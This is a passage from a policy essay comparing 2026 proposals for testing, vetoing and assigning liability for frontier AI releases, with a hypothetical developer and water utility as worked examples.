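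*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, borrows from the regulation of nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens and banks. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while a model is still under development. The proposal is unsigned, so it is hard to judge who would support it in Congress.

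| Proposal | Who tests? | Who can block a release? | What if testing runs late? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The developer, qualified outsiders and, for the most advanced models, the government | The government, through graduated limits that a law would authorise in advance | The executive summary sets no rule | The executive summary sets no rule |
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus outside assessors it has certified | Only the developer | The developer may release without penalty | Developers stay accountable for "severe harms", with no blanket protection, but the standard is undefined |
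| The November framework | Federal examiners inside the company | It states no power to block | It sets no deadline, since examiners work alongside the developers | Defence contractors that hide or recklessly ignore risks; it proposes nothing for civilian uses |

Suppose Halden submits a model to CAISI under OpenAI's plan, and the law gives CAISI 45 days to evaluate it. On day 40, CAISI finds that the model can take over a water-plant controller in 14 of 20 attempts, and recommends that Halden restrict access. Halden can still release the model to everyone the next day, as long as it publishes the finding and its response. If CAISI has not finished by day 45 because it is busy with two other models, Halden can release the model with no finding to publish.

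In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed Institute for Security and Technology review of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) identifies this as the plan's central weakness. An evaluator that cannot withhold permission "is not really a gate", and because of the deadline, developers need not even wait for test results when CAISI is most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension for late tests instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's reason for the deadline is fair, because an agency could otherwise block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. An extension of, say, 30 days would also prevent that.

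A published warning would still have some force. If Halden ignored CAISI and the model then helped someone poison a town's water, the victims' lawyers would have strong evidence that Halden knew of the danger. The government also has other powers. In June it used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, but that order gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. Developers might well be better off with a formal veto that includes written reasons and a right of appeal.

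Other plans include a veto. Khan reports that Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, would bar the release of any model that fails a mandatory review, whether by CAISI or an independent organisation. Under either plan, Halden would have to keep its model off the market until it had fixed the problem.

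Microsoft proposes a more gradual approach, in which a law would let the government first request information and more testing, then impose conditions on deployment, and if necessary restrict a developer's access to computing power. For Halden, the first step might be a release limited to vetted customers. The November framework is harder to apply because it borrows the idea of resident examiners without stating what happens if a company ignores them. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have influence because their agencies can order a bank to change its practices or a reactor to shut down.

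All the proposals give little detail on compensation. Khan calls OpenAI's rejection of blanket protection "a stance rather than a standard", since it does not settle how careful a developer must be or who may sue. American law on nuclear power is more definite. Since 1957, it has limited what the industry owes for a reactor accident in return for a guaranteed source of money. Each operator must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if another operator's losses exceed that operator's cover. Together, these now make about $16 billion available. A similar scheme for frontier developers could compensate the people who lost power in Halden's blackout, whom negligence law would mostly leave with nothing, but it would also cap what a careless developer has to pay.

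The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. Khan warns that overriding the state laws is quick, whereas the tests and certified assessors could take years to develop. If Congress overrode the state laws first, Halden would be free of SB 53 before CAISI was ready to replace it.

### Can a government judge these models?

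CAISI is small for the job that most of these proposals would give it. Third Way puts its budget at $15 million, while Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. But there are only about five leading developers, so a government team might be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified assessors.

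Public bodies can do serious technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although paid outsiders had found none. Governments can also hire outside help. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for federally funded research centres to assess the government's AI testing standards, because a body that both writes and marks a test has nobody else to catch its mistakes.

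Aviation shows the danger of a regulator depending too much on the companies it regulates. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking because they know the aircraft best. Boeing's 737 MAX passed this process with a flawed flight-control system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had done so. A regulator's power to block releases is therefore of little use unless its staff can tell when a company is wrong.

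But the same case weakens the argument for relying on self-policing. Boeing had the expertise and stood to lose its reputation and customers, yet it misjudged the risk under pressure to compete with Airbus. The government's lack of expertise seems to me a reason to pay for more expertise.

In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had proposed the idea in an essay, comparing the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA works partly because the law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. Without those two features, an AI version would still rely on voluntary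 commitments.

### Would rules help China catch up?

If American developers have to wait for a test and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose some of its lead. White reports that in September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow its development. That is a good reason to be wary of a long, one-sided halt. A test lasting a few weeks would sacrifice much less, and OpenAI already lost about seven weeks to its cancelled release.

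Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May as a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China. The agreements are voluntary, but a test takes as long as it would if it were required. China also regulates AI before release. Since 2023, it has required many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment, though mainly to control what they say about politics.

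Nuclear power is the best historical example for people who fear regulation. The United States has started up three new reactors this century, while China has started up more than 50. American critics blame part of the difference on slow and changing safety rules, and they are probably partly right. But China also requires licences for its reactors, and American reactors were also held back by cheap gas, weak demand and badly managed construction.

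In aviation, strict rules have also been a commercial advantage. American manufacturers and airlines lobbied for the 1926 federal law that introduced licensing, because crashes by untrained pilots were frightening away passengers and investors. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, but two years later neither American nor European regulators had certified it, which kept it out of two of the largest markets. Passing a respected test might similarly help an American AI model compete with a cheaper Chinese one when a hospital is choosing between them. It would not help much against models whose weights anyone can download, because many users will care more about the price.

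### What would delay cost defenders?

OpenAI argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can help people repair software before attackers have equally good tools. A mandatory test that kept a new model from defenders for three months would waste part of that period. The June shutdown also wasted some of it by cutting off the defenders who were using Mythos 5.

A model can help defenders before it goes on public sale, so a mandatory test could run during a restricted release like Project Glasswing. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can fly a new aircraft under an experimental certificate while officials are still assessing the design, but it cannot sell tickets. OpenAI's plan would let a company share an untested model with researchers and testing partners during CAISI's review. Congress could extend that access to a limited number of defenders, on condition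 that they keep the model in a secure environment.

Slow repair also weakens the argument about delay. It matters less if a model that finds more flaws arrives a month later when thousands of known flaws are still unfixed.

Binding standards for infrastructure operators can take years to come into force. In July 2016, after hackers had cut power in Ukraine, the US electricity regulator told NERC to write a standard on the security of utilities' suppliers. The standard took effect in October 2020. An AI law that named particular tests would probably have the same problem. A law could instead specify who must submit a model and who can block it, and leave the tests to a body that can change them within weeks. The FAA already does something similar in emergencies, when it can order airlines to inspect or repair an aircraft immediately, without the usual public consultation.

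### Does infrastructure need rules of its own?

Most proposals focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's proposal covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research. The November framework's hazard scale covers mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model could pass every test under either proposal and still give Fenwick Water bad advice about chlorine.

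Microsoft has paid more attention to this. Its 2023 blueprint singled out AI that controls electrical grids and water systems, as Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported. The December 2026 framework would require an external "safety brake" for high-consequence systems. Operators would test the brake in advance and could use it to pause or isolate an AI system. The framework would also give every agent an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires. At Fenwick, such a brake could disconnect the assistant from the chlorine pump, but the utility would still need someone who could run the pump by hand.

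Supporters of general rules can point out that operators already have their own regulators, and that separate AI rules could contradict existing ones. This objection is reasonable for electricity, where NERC's standards already cover cybersecurity, but much weaker for water. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

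One of those groups, the American Water Works Association, has since supported a bill to create a water equivalent of NERC, in which the industry would draft cybersecurity standards and the agency would approve them. The new body would be a good place to write rules for AI in water plants, including requirements for manual controls and regular practice operating without the model. Small utilities would need funding to comply, for example to hire a second technician.

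However, rules for operators would not bind the developer. Only the developer can carry out some duties, such as testing a new model on industrial controllers before release, warning utilities about a dangerous fault, and giving them notice before withdrawing a model they depend on. A general AI law could impose these duties. Operators could help write the tests, because Fenwick's engineers know things about its equipment that Halden's may not, such as which valve must never close.
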